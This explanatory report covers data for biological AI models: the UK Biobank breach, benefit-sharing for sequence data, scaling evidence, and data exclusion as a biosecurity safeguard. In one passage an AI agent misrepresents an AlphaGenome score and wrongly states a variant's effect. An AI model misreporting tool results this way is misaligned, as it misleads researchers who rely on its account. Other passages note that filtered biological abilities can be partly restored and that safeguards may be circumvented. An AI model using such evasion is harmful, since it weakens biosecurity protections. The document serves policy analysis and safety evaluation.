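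UK Biobank closed its platform on 23 April and told researchers to expect it back in early May. On 13 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that a phased reopening was still being planned, with closer vetting of researchers and institutions. The University of Manchester's notice *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a briefing on 16 December about the staged reopening. Staff will now check files before researchers can download them, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*.

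The new checks cannot recover older copies. Before August 2024, UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions download data, and about 700 institutions have failed to confirm that they deleted theirs after their agreements expired. Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026) includes an account by a parliamentarian who led a UK Biobank study about ten years ago and says his team deleted everything once its paper appeared in 2020, as the agreement required. UK Biobank has a contractual right to audit such deletions, and the committee wants it to do so.

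People disagree about how much harm a leaked copy could do. The files contain no names or addresses, but the news site Arab48 reported in March 2026 that journalists had found one volunteer's diagnoses in data researchers had posted online by mistake. The journalists needed only the volunteer's month and year of birth and details of an operation. UK Biobank replied that it knew of no volunteer who had been identified. Its committee later limited that claim to volunteers who had not cooperated in being identified, and called for outside research into the risk.

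medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, from a group that campaigns on medical privacy, dismisses the review as "neither comprehensive nor forensic". An expert who commented for the Science Media Centre praised it for looking well beyond the immediate cause. Three of the reviewers were UK Biobank trustees, so it was at least not a fully independent investigation.

### Sequences from plants, animals and microbes

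Treaties on genetic resources cover non-human life. The Convention on Biological Diversity, in force since 1993, established that countries and communities conserving these resources should share in the benefits. The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, requires collectors to get permission before taking physical samples and to agree on how to share the benefits, which might include royalties on a drug, joint research or training for local scientists. The United States has not ratified the Convention, but American collectors must still obey the law of the country where they take samples.

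These rules were written for users who would need the physical material. Once someone has sequenced a plant's DNA and uploaded the result, a company can develop a medicine from it without handling the plant, as El Espectador's *COP17* explains. Negotiators call such data digital sequence information and have discussed it since 2016, but they have not agreed on a definition. Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI* describes draft groupings that begin with DNA and RNA, then add proteins, then metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and use. A narrow definition could leave out much of the data used to train AI models of proteins.

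In 2022 governments agreed that users of sequence data should share the benefits. In 2024 they created the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. Its managers ask large companies in industries that use such data, including AI, to contribute 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue, without trying to trace which company used which sequence. At least half the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

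A company counts as large if it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. A start-up with $200 million in the bank, few sales and no profit would exceed only the first. Many developers of biological models may therefore owe nothing, even nominally, although their largest backers exceed the thresholds.

Companies pay into the Cali Fund voluntarily, and almost none have. By 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588 from five small companies, though it was expected to raise about $1 billion a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments Years After Countries Agreed To* (2026). The first payment, of $1,000, came from the British company TierraViva AI. Zero Carbon Analytics estimated that the 15 largest drug companies could have contributed a total of $756 million based on their 2025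 results, according to UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target*. At a UN summit in Armenia in October 2026, governments failed to agree on the fund's rules and postponed decisions until 2028.

Part of the obstacle is free-riding, which also makes shared datasets hard to fund. In The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*, Juliette Landry of the think tank IDDRI says a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. A company may also have to pay twice, because Brazil, India and South Africa have their own benefit-sharing laws. The drug industry's international federation adds that not every medicine depends on digital sequence data.

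### The charge of biopiracy

Critics use the word "biopiracy" for taking genetic resources or traditional knowledge without permission or a fair return. In *AI's Large Looting Models?*, a case study for the campaign organisation ETC Group, Thomas argues that AI has set off a new wave of it. Developers want more varied sequences, so collectors are going back to biodiverse regions as they did in the 1990s. He doubts that local communities fully understand what they are handing over. Many of the sequences already in use date from before generative AI, so the people who allowed the sampling cannot have agreed to this use. He writes that once a sequence has entered a model, nobody can trace or retrieve it, which makes compensation nearly impossible.

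Thomas also expects AI-designed products to take business from small farmers. His example is Arzeda, a US company that used AI to design an enzyme for making a better-tasting stevia sweetener. The Guaraní people of Paraguay first cultivated stevia, and he argues that the new product competes directly with the farmed crop. But the enzyme works on a compound that manufacturers usually extract from stevia leaves, so growers may lose less than he suggests.

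His point about old consents is the strongest, since it follows from the dates alone. His evidence on how data is collected now is weaker, and he names no community that a company misled. One of his examples is also out of date. He reports that the drug company Regeneron bought the genetic-testing firm 23andMe's database, with DNA from more than 15 million people, for $256 million. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder later outbid Regeneron.

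Thomas mainly criticizes Basecamp Research, the company behind the Trillion Gene Atlas. Basecamp presents its agreements as the remedy for biopiracy. It says it obtains permission before sampling and promises its partners royalties if their sequences earn money. pharmaphorum reports new partnerships in Chile and Argentina but does not give a royalty rate or explain what would trigger a payment. By Thomas's own account, Basecamp pays communities to collect samples from their territories and records where each sequence came from, so it should know whom to pay.

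Deciding how much to pay is much harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model trained on 10 billion genes designs a drug that earns $100 million, and that the company sets aside 1% of this for its partners. An equal split would give a hundredth of a cent per gene, so a park that supplied a million genes would get $100, which is too little to matter. If the company paid only for the sequences most like the drug, one park might get the whole $1 million, while the suppliers of most of the data that made the model work got nothing.

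Scientists who depend on open databases worry that requiring a permit for every sequence would make ordinary research unworkable. Users of the three main public databases make 34 million downloads a year, and biologists routinely compare a new sequence with all the known ones. If each sequence had its own terms, a team tracking an outbreak might have to get thousands of permissions before making that comparison. These scientists generally prefer to keep access free and collect money separately from companies that profit from the data, which is how the Cali Fund works. The best argument against this approach is that the fund, which relies on voluntary payments, has so far raised about $10,000.

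### From a soil sample to a licensed model

A developer who wants to design enzymes for washing powder might license a dataset that began with soil from a national park. Each transfer between the park and the developer needs its own permission, and the record of the previous transfer can be lost each time.

| Step | Permission needed | How the record can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| A team collects soil | A national permit, consent from the park and local communities, and terms for sharing benefits | The permit covers soil and does not mention sequences or AI |
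| A foreign laboratory sequences the microbes | An agreement that allows export and sequencing | The laboratory gives the samples new numbers and files the permit elsewhere |
| The laboratory uploads the sequences | A right to publish them | The uploader leaves the country of origin blank |
| A company makes and tests 50,000 of the proteins | A right to use the sequences commercially | The results carry a database number but no link to the permit |
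| A data supplier merges the results with other collections | A right from each owner to license the data onward | One new licence takes the place of dozens of older terms |
| The developer trains a model and sells access | Rights to train, to keep the model and to sell its use | The weights contain no list of sources |

The upload is probably the weakest point. Only 16% of sequences in the main public databases include a country of origin, according to a 2024 study for the Convention, cited by Asianet Newsable. A better licence at the end of the chain cannot fix this, because a supplier cannot grant rights it never had. The developer can make the supplier guarantee that the rights are in order and cover any losses if they are not, which protects the developer financially but gives the park nothing.

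If the samples had come from patients, consent forms would have replaced the collecting permit, and privacy law would also have applied. EU law treats genetic data as especially sensitive. Removing names may not exempt the data from that law, because other details can still identify someone.

### Lawful origin and safe use

A model can be open to misuse even if every permission in such a chain is in order. A park authority considers who has rights to the soil and what the country will gain, while an ethics committee mainly considers the volunteers. Neither is likely to have the expertise to judge what a model could learn once a developer combines the data with other collections. The people misuse would endanger may also live far from where the samples came from, and nobody will have asked for their consent.

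A company could take the gene for a sweetener without permission and wrong the community the gene came from, without adding to anyone's ability to cause harm. A laboratory could hold every permit and consent for its measurements of how a virus infects human cells, but the data would still need a separate dual-use review before anyone released them or trained a model on them.

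## How much does new data add to what models can do?

Someone who pays for biological data would like to know beforehand how much it will improve a model. For text, developers can estimate this by fitting a scaling law to the results of many training runs. The best-known version comes from a 2022 DeepMind study of language models called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of the model's errors on examples it did not train on. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the amount of training data, counted in word fragments for text and in amino acids or DNA letters for biology. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, because the information given does not determine every detail. A and B set how much error a small model and a small dataset add. The exponents a and b set how quickly those two errors shrink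 as N and D grow.

Suppose a model guesses hidden amino acids in proteins. If it gave all 20 amino acids equal odds, its loss would be about 3.0. The table uses constants made up to keep the arithmetic simple: E = 1, A = 4,000, B = 10,000 and a = b = 0.5.

| Parameters (N) | Amino acids in training data (D) | Error from model size | Error from limited data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 million | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
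| 10 billion | 100 million | 0.04 | 1.0 | 2.04 |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 0.004 | 1.0 | 2.004 |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 0.04 | 0.1 | 1.14 |

The first hundredfold increase in model size cuts the loss by 0.36, but the second cuts it by only 0.036. No model trained on the original data could reach a loss below 2.0, because making a model larger doesn't reduce the error from limited data. Giving the 10-billion-parameter model a hundred times more data cuts its loss by 0.9, 25 times as much as making it a hundred times larger.

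The exponent b matters most to a buyer of data. Halving the error from limited data takes four times as much data at b = 0.5 and about a thousand times as much at b = 0.1.

The formula also treats every item of data as equally informative. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) added a term for data quality and tested it by putting measured amounts of noise into training data for translation and text prediction. Loss changed predictably with quality, and a smaller model trained on cleaner data could do as well as a larger one. The noise was artificial, though, and a single quality score may not capture the faults in biological data.

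### Repeated and unevenly sampled sequences

Two nearly identical proteins from related species count twice in D, but a model learns little from the second. If a thousand species inherited the same stretch of DNA from one ancestor, a database may hold a thousand copies of the result of one evolutionary event. Biologists have also sequenced some branches of life far more than others. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026), a review of what biological models can reliably do, reports that protein models give higher scores to sequences from well-studied branches. A protein's high score may therefore partly reflect how many of its relatives were in the database, rather than how well it works.

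In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) tested how training on more protein sequences affects a model's predictions. They used 14 models of the same design, each trained on a different year's version of a public protein database, from 2011 to 2024. Each model scored mutated proteins from 213 laboratory datasets, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the model's ranking and the measured one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

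Adding more sequences did not reliably help. The correlation fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained about a billion sequences, and in the best year it averaged only 0.38. New entries increasingly resembled old ones. Later versions of the database tended to help with proteins that have many known relatives, but proteins with few relatives had weak or declining results. Each model came from a single training run, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

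Functional data helped much more. When the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to 10% of the measurements in a dataset, the average correlation between its predictions and the remaining measurements rose to 0.52. With 80% of the measurements, it reached about 0.675. These figures are probably too optimistic for mutations at untested positions, because the training and test mutations could affect the same position in a protein. But when the researchers trained and tested the model on different positions, more measurements still improved the predictions, whereas a later version of the sequence database gave no consistent benefit.

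The team also examined beta-lactamase, an enzyme that lets bacteria resist penicillin. Sequences alone did help here, raising the correlation from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 over the years. But a single laboratory dataset from 2012 was enough to reach about 0.6 with any of the 14 models. This comparison overstates the value of the laboratory data, because the later experiments used as the test had measured almost the same mutations.

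Satter, Islam and Islam (2026), in *Pruning DNA Sequence*, stopped showing a DNA model any sequence it had already learned to predict well. This cut the amount of sequence processed during training by up to 96%, with little loss of performance on later tasks. The result is better evidence that repeating easy sequences wastes computing power than that 96% of the data were useless, because each run began with a full pass through the dataset. Developers usually make many passes, and if the normal recipe has 28, stopping after the first would already save 96%. When the team instead discarded sequences at random before training, the models did worse for the same saving.

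*GENEB* (2026) compared 40 DNA models on 100 tasks and found that larger models generally did better, with a significant relationship between size and performance in 11 of 13 groups of tasks. It also found 25 cases in which a model beat another at least five times its size. Developers often change the data and design along with the size, so comparing finished models doesn't show how much each contributed.

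### Lower error and more useful predictions

*A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) predicted that further scaling would improve protein models substantially, because their loss falls smoothly with scale and even heavily trained models still seemed undertrained. Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* claims the first real-world evidence of scaling laws for protein design. Profluent sells protein design, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

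Cai and colleagues, by contrast, report that larger protein models do not consistently predict the effects of mutations better. Both findings can be true, because a model can reduce its loss by learning which amino acids a particular group of bacteria prefers, and this may not help it recognise a mutation that stops a human protein from working. For many practical tasks, models seem to learn the useful patterns early in training. A falling loss is therefore only weak evidence that drug candidates will improve, so a buyer who wants better ones needs to test the candidates themselves.

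### Basecamp's EDEN models

Basecamp Research makes the most direct commercial argument for collecting more sequences. *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) describes models that Basecamp built with NVIDIA. The largest has 28 billion parameters and was trained on 9.7 trillion DNA letters from BaseData, Basecamp's private collection.

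To compare BaseData with public data, the developers trained models of three sizes on 350 billion DNA letters from each. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between for the next letter. Lower is better, and random guessing among the four DNA letters would give 4. The model trained on public data did better at 100 million parameters, but the BaseData model did better at 7 billion. BaseData's continuous stretches of DNA averaged about 18,000 letters, compared with 4,000 in the public set, and the developers think only the larger models could use the extra context.

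Both sets were the same size, so the comparison tests the kind of data, not the amount. It also can't separate the effect of Basecamp's new species from that of its longer stretches. This matters for the company's planned Trillion Gene Atlas because, if length explains most of the gain, sequencing known environments more thoroughly might help as much as visiting new ones.

Basecamp Research's conference poster *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* reports a scaling exponent of about 0.058 on BaseData and 0.047 on public data. If these exponents describe how perplexity falls with computing power, as the chart in the preprint suggests, ten times the computing power would reduce perplexity by about an eighth on BaseData and a tenth on public data. That difference is meaningful if it holds, but it is based on only three model sizes per dataset. Phil Lorenz,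 Basecamp's chief technology officer, describes the scaling as "much steeper" in AAP's *Basecamp Research Launches Trillion Gene Atlas to Scale AI-Designed Therapeutics*, which seems to overstate the difference.

The laboratory results are more impressive than the perplexities. Of 33 peptides that EDEN designed to kill bacteria, 32 worked in laboratory tests. EDEN also designed enzymes that insert DNA at a chosen place in a genome, for possible use in gene therapy. Their overall success rate is 63.2% in the preprint's abstract but 53.6% in its main text. Either rate would be useful to a drug developer, though the designs are still far from being medicines.

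These successes do not show how much BaseData contributed. The largest EDEN model did better on the enzyme task than the smaller ones, but the developers had increased the model size, the general training data and the number of task-specific examples (from about 3,300 to 4 million) together. The model tended to come closer to natural enzymes in families with many examples in BaseData, which suggests that relevant data helped more than sheer variety.

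Basecamp posted the preprint before peer review, and the conference poster also comes from the company. University of Pennsylvania researchers supervised the antibiotic work, but they were co-authors, so their involvement was not an independent check. An independent check would train matching models on BaseData and on public sequences, then test them on the same unseen examples. Outsiders would need Basecamp's data to do this.

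### Cell-response models and simple baselines

Biohub's Virtual Biology Initiative is meant to supply data for cell-response models, which predict how the activity of thousands of genes will change when someone switches off one gene or adds a drug. In a typical test, researchers hide the results of some experiments and compare the model's predictions with those of a much simpler method, called a baseline. One baseline always predicts the average of the training experiments, whichever gene the researchers switched off.

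Cai and colleagues cite several studies in which this average, or a simple linear formula, matched or beat large models. Two well-known cell models, Geneformer and scGPT, also did no better than simple methods when researchers used the models' internal descriptions of cells without further training. Most of the data these models were first trained on recorded cells as they were found. A model can learn from such data that two genes are usually active together without learning whether one controls the other.

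The main reply is that the scoring was poor. Treated cells often differ from untreated ones in ways that have little to do with the particular gene, such as a general stress response. If these shared changes dominate the score, predicting the average scores well, and predicting the gene's specific effect improves a model's score only a little. When researchers calibrated the scores against both an uninformative average and a positive control (a prediction known to contain the right signal), several deep-learning models did beat the simple baselines.

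The reply is convincing about the metrics, but it doesn't settle how much models would gain from more data. Weak results could come from a shortage of perturbation data, an unsuitable model design or noise in the measurements. To tell these causes apart, developers would have to train the same model on progressively larger sets of experiments and test it on cells and treatments absent from the training data.

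Good test data are scarce too. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) fixed its plan in advance and tested three cell models on data outside the set used to train them for the task, but it could not rule out that the models' original training had included the test data. Both datasets it used came from the same study family, so the test could not show whether the predictions would hold in another laboratory.

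The difficulty extends beyond cells. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that biological models still struggle with cases that differ greatly from their training data, and particularly with the effects of mutations in viruses. Specialised tools also still beat large, broadly trained models at specific tasks. Cai and colleagues report that once researchers removed close relatives of the training sequences from a test, most of 21 RNA models did no better at predicting how the molecules fold than a method that started from a plain listing of the letters in each sequence.

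This gives data buyers a reason to favor variety. Another million measurements of a familiar cell type may improve a model's benchmark score without making it any more reliable on rare cell types.

### General-purpose models

GPT and Claude can improve at biology without training on new measurements. Papers and textbooks already contain the conclusions of many experiments, often with an explanation of why they matter. Cai and colleagues note that part of what cell models learn from gene-activity data may already be in written descriptions of genes.

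Expert-written material adds worked problems and corrections. A developer can pay biologists to write questions with checkable answers, then reward the model during training when it gets them right. This makes long chains of reasoning more reliable, but it cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life-science model released in April 2026, beat the company's GPT-5.4 on six of 11 tasks in one biology benchmark, according to NTI.

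Tools can give a general-purpose model access to patterns that text doesn't contain. ContagionLive (2026) reports that researchers can now use EDEN's antibiotic-design model through Claude. A user can therefore benefit from Basecamp's private sequences even if Claude never trained on them.

A system called BioReason connects a language model to Evo 2, a large DNA model. The language model alone was right 90% of the time when asked which disease a genetic variant causes, because the question described the gene and its biological pathway in words. When it had to judge from the DNA sequence whether a variant was harmful, it was right 49% of the time. Adding Evo 2 raised this to 80%, but some of the gain may have come from patterns in the questions instead of the DNA, because BioReason was just as accurate in a later test when researchers shuffled the biological inputs.

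An AI agent can also reach a correct answer without using the tool properly. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that identified the right gene behind a cholesterol-related variant and cited a score from AlphaGenome, Google DeepMind's DNA model. But AlphaGenome had scored two other genes higher. The agent also claimed that the variant reduced the gene's activity, whereas experiments show an increase.

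Laboratory feedback gives a model the result of an experiment it has just proposed, which neither text nor tools can provide. OpenAI's work with Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 helped find cheaper recipes for making a protein, is an early example. Experts told NTI that automated laboratories like Ginkgo's can still handle only particular workflows and lack a human researcher's flexibility. But NTI expects a continuous loop of design, testing and retraining to be the most important development of the next two to five years.

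### What developers report about biological risk

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards. NTI compared the cards for two models from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and found that the companies had placed them in equivalent risk tiers. Both models could give meaningful help to someone with some technical background, but neither company judged that its model could match an expert's help in developing a novel catastrophic weapon.

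These are the companies' own judgements about models with safeguards. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, was unsure how well GPT-5.5's safeguards would withstand attempts to get around them. Anthropic called the remaining catastrophic risk from its model "very low but not negligible". Both companies have since released newer models, so the April classifications cannot be taken as an upper limit for current models.

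The tiers also reveal little about the effect of training data. A model might reach a higher tier because it reasons better, uses tools better or has learned from more expert material, and the classification does not separate these causes. Experts interviewed by NTI also said that governments and developers have produced many tests without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, so it is often unclear how to respond to a result.

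### The 2026 trial of novices

A model that answers questions well may still be of limited help in the laboratory. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 participants with little experience attempted laboratory tasks related to virology, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and others without. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that AI did not significantly improve participants' ability to complete the tasks, although it modestly improved their progress on intermediate steps.

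The likely explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing something. A manual can describe how healthy cells look under a microscope, but a beginner may still misjudge them. On a written test of virology troubleshooting, by contrast, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

Results on digital tasks were also very different. In another 2026 study, novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The gap between the two studies makes the written score a poor substitute for a laboratory trial. It is not a precise estimate of how much harder laboratory work is, because the studies measured different things.

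The trial had 153 participants, so its null result could have missed a modest effect. A separate laboratory study found higher completion rates with AI, but had too few participants to rule out chance. A later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues argues that researchers overestimate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Most importantly, the trial tested models from mid-2025, which are now more than a year old. It is good evidence about beginners using those models, but weak evidence about current models or about trained biologists, who can ask better questions and recognise bad advice.

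### What could carry over to sensitive areas

Some abilities learned from harmless data should also apply to dangerous biology. The same chemistry governs how all proteins fold, so a model trained on the stability of industrial enzymes will have some ability to predict the stability of other proteins. Skills such as writing analysis software, planning experiments and interpreting results are even more general. Restricting one category of biological data would probably leave much of these abilities intact.

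Predicting how easily a virus spreads or how severe a disease it causes seems to need more specific data, because these traits depend on the virus, the person it infects and that person's immune response. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), a summary of the National Academies' 2025 report, explains that the necessary training data did not exist at sufficient scale and quality. The National Academies committee concluded that AI tools could design single molecules but not a new virus capable of causing an epidemic.

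That assessment is already partly dated. Researchers have since used DNA models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked. But they started from a known virus, and later research found that working designs stayed close to known sequences. Chan and colleagues report that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen and confirmed the design in experiments. The results with bacterial viruses are a reason to take that possibility seriously, but they cannot show how much more data designing a human pathogen would need.

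If the protein results are a guide, the number of sequences in a dataset will be a poor measure of how sensitive it is. A small set of functional measurements on the relevant trait could advance a capability of concern more than a billion ordinary sequences would. A capability of concern is an ability that could materially help someone cause large-scale harm. This inference comes from harmless proteins and may not hold for traits that depend on a whole organism.

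None of the tests described here measured how a capability of concern grows with the amount of data. Evaluators have good reason not to confirm dangerous predictions by experiment, so they must rely on safer substitutes whose accuracy is uncertain. Private data make the question harder to answer. NTI reports that Isomorphic Labs attributes substantial gains in its drug-design system to proprietary data and methods, but outsiders cannot tell how much the data contributed. A developer could get a more direct answer by comparing versions of the same model trained with and without a category of data.

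## Does leaving sensitive data out of training reduce dangerous abilities?

To test a safeguard called data exclusion, the developers of the protein model ESM3 trained one version without data on viruses and compared it with a version trained with that data. Data exclusion means leaving chosen data out of training to limit what a model learns. Most other safeguards act on a model that already has an ability, so a chatbot that refuses a question about a toxin may still be able to answer it. A model trained without the relevant data should have less information to reveal.

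### How a developer excludes data

The developer first defines which data to exclude. "Dangerous biology" is too vague for software to apply, so the developer needs a specific rule, such as excluding all proteins found only in viruses. This broad rule is easy to apply but removes much useful data. A narrower rule, such as excluding measurements of how severe a disease a virus causes, keeps more useful data but requires experts to judge which data it covers.

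Sensitive data is easier to find among sequences than in text. Databases label many sequences with the species they came from, and software can search for unlabelled sequences that closely resemble the labelled ones. Sensitive text could be in any document, so developers train a classifier to estimate how likely each document is to contain it.

When the unwanted subject is rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can discard more harmless documents than harmful ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a billion documents, of which a million cover the unwanted subject. The classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The developer discards 950,000 documents on the subject along with about 10 million harmless ones, and 50,000 documents on the subject remain. A stricter setting would catch more of the 50,000 but discard even more harmless text.

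To learn what removing the data did, the developer needs to train two models of the same size and design for the same length of time, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. Without the model trained on unfiltered data, a low score might only mean that the task is hard. Training two models costs about twice as much as training one, which is a reason to run the comparison on small models.

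Developers then test both models for the unwanted ability and for useful ones. They usually measure the unwanted ability with a stand-in, such as predicting published laboratory results. The most informative tests of useful abilities are those close to the excluded category. A model trained without virus data will almost certainly still predict the shapes of human proteins, but it may be much less helpful to someone designing a vaccine.

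### ESM3 and Evo 2

ESM3 designs new proteins from partial descriptions of their sequence, shape or function. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, released a small version, ESM3-open, for anyone to download. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) compared models from three generations of the ESM family. ESM3-open was the only model they compared that was trained without viral sequences. EvolutionaryScale presumably excluded them from this version because it could not monitor or cut off people who had downloaded it.

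According to Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers removed virus-related data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of regulated pathogens and toxins. They also removed potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what proteins do. They removed 10.6 million sequences, about 0.4% of the natural proteins they had collected. They then compared ESM3-open with a matching unfiltered model.

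| Test | Unfiltered twin | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations in viral proteins (correlation) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations in other proteins (correlation) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Shapes of viral proteins (score from 0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

ESM3-open's predictions for the viral proteins have a correlation of about 0.17 with laboratory measurements. A standard table of how readily one amino acid replaces another scores about the same, though it contains no information about any particular protein family. ESM3-open had therefore learned almost nothing specific about how these viral proteins tolerate mutations. Leaving the sensitive data out of training barely changed its predictions for other proteins.

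The model's predictions of the shapes of viral proteins worsened much less, presumably because it could apply much of what it had learned about folding from the proteins of cells. Leaving data out seems to work better on abilities that depend on the history of a particular group of proteins than on those that depend on general rules.

Even the matching model trained on unfiltered data was poor at predicting viral mutations, and an older statistical method did better. The filter therefore weakened an ability that was already modest. The developers ran the tests themselves, and the viral score is an average over only 28 laboratory datasets, so it is weak evidence about any one virus.

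Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi. According to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*, they did this to reduce potential misuse.

According to *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026), the developers reported in the 2026 *Nature* version of their paper that the exclusion had weakened both Evo 2's modelling of human viruses and its predictions about them. BioNews adds that Evo 2 produced only random DNA when prompted to generate the excluded viruses. The random DNA is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even a model trained on the missing data might have failed to write a working genome, which is much harder than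 ranking mutations.

ESM3-open's filter covered viruses generally, but Evo 2's developers kept those that infect bacteria in the training data. Researchers have since used the Evo models to design working viruses of that kind, which might one day treat infections. Evo 2's narrower filter thus preserved at least one useful ability that excluding all viral data would probably have weakened.

### Can a filter separate viruses from everything else?

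A model trained only on the proteins of cells might still learn about viruses indirectly, but Bigot and colleagues provide some evidence that this learning is limited. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at filling in hidden amino acids. For a mid-sized model called ESMC, the median was 3.2 for familiar cell proteins and 15.3 for viral ones. Cell proteins added to databases after the model was trained scored 5.3, so being new to the model made a protein only slightly harder to predict. Viral proteins seem to follow somewhat different patterns, so excluding them from training should help limit what a model learns about viruses.

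But some viral proteins have close counterparts in cells. Retroviruses, for example, copy their RNA into DNA with an enzyme whose relatives also occur in plant and animal genomes. A model can still learn from those relatives unless the filter removes the cell proteins too.

Larger models also learn more from rare data. In the databases used to train the ESM models, groups of cell proteins outnumber groups of viral proteins by 119 to 1. The smallest ESMC model, with 300 million parameters, reconstructed about 5% of human-virus proteins well, while the largest, with 6 billion, reconstructed about 17% well. The gains varied widely between virus families. These figures suggest that sequences a filter misses by accident could matter more as models grow. They do not show that a larger model can overcome an exclusion, because ESMC's training data included viruses.

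Biohub made ESMC freely available in May 2026 and did not say in its announcement that any data had been excluded from training. It may consider ESMC less risky than ESM3, because ESMC mainly produces numerical descriptions of proteins for other software to use. But the team that removed viral data from one open model's training set has since released another open model trained on viral data.

### Filtering the text that chatbots learn from

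The text that general-purpose models learn from may repeat the same fact in a research paper, a textbook and an online discussion. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried several classifiers for finding harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language. They removed the documents their classifier flagged and trained models from scratch on the rest.

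In an Anthropic experiment, filtering sensitive data out of training lowered a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing shrank from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8, which Anthropic describes as a 33% reduction. It found no meaningful loss of useful abilities. The result is encouraging, but the unfiltered model scored only slightly above guessing, and a three-point drop is a weak guide to how filtering would affect a much more capable model.

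*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, found a larger effect. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. To filter the text, they ran a quick search for terms that might indicate biological threats, then used a classifier to check only the documents it found. Filtering this way took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

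The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about biological threats and did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also resisted later training on the missing material for more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training. This resistance matters more than the initial score for a model that anyone can download and modify.

The same study found that the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was included in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a chatbot can search the web. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, which might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. The study measured side effects mainly on unrelated subjects, so it is a poor guide to how much less useful a filtered model would be to a vaccine researcher.

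OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had filtered hazardous biological material from the training text of its open language models, gpt-oss. In July 2026, however, the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body, warned against relying on filtering. Its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* suggests that AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools using public literature and software, or help users restore abilities that developers had filtered out. These concerns are preliminary, and the brief does not estimate how likely either outcome is.

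### Why one developer's exclusion protects less when the data are public

Later work found that someone who has the excluded data can use it to partly restore the ability lost by excluding it from an openly released biological model. Chan and colleagues describe the recovered ability as modest but conclude that data filtering alone is not enough.

The protection from leaving sensitive data out of training therefore depends partly on how easily other people can get the data. A developer that leaves out data anyone can download limits only its own model. Restricting access to approved researchers makes the exclusion harder to reverse and prevents competitors from simply training on the same data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University makes this argument in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). She wants legitimate researchers to have access, but says of the sensitive data that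 "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

Controlling access is much more practical for new data than for existing data. Copies of the public sequence databases are already on thousands of computers, and no law could recall them all. A commissioned dataset starts with one laboratory and a known funder, and they can decide who gets access before anyone makes a copy. For this reason, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) directs its proposals at newly created data.

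They also argue that controlling data could make it safer to release models openly. If the data needed to restore a dangerous ability are hard to get, developers have less reason to withhold a filtered model. A university group that cannot afford to run a monitored online service might benefit most, because it could publish its model while a better-funded institution controls the sensitive data.

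Exclusion also complicates safety testing. A filtered model may do badly on every test before release, but those tests measure only its current abilities. Trump and colleagues recommend that evaluators also consider what a model could plausibly gain from additional biological data. They note that this is difficult with private and state-controlled datasets, because outsiders don't know what they contain.

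### How many models have any safeguard?

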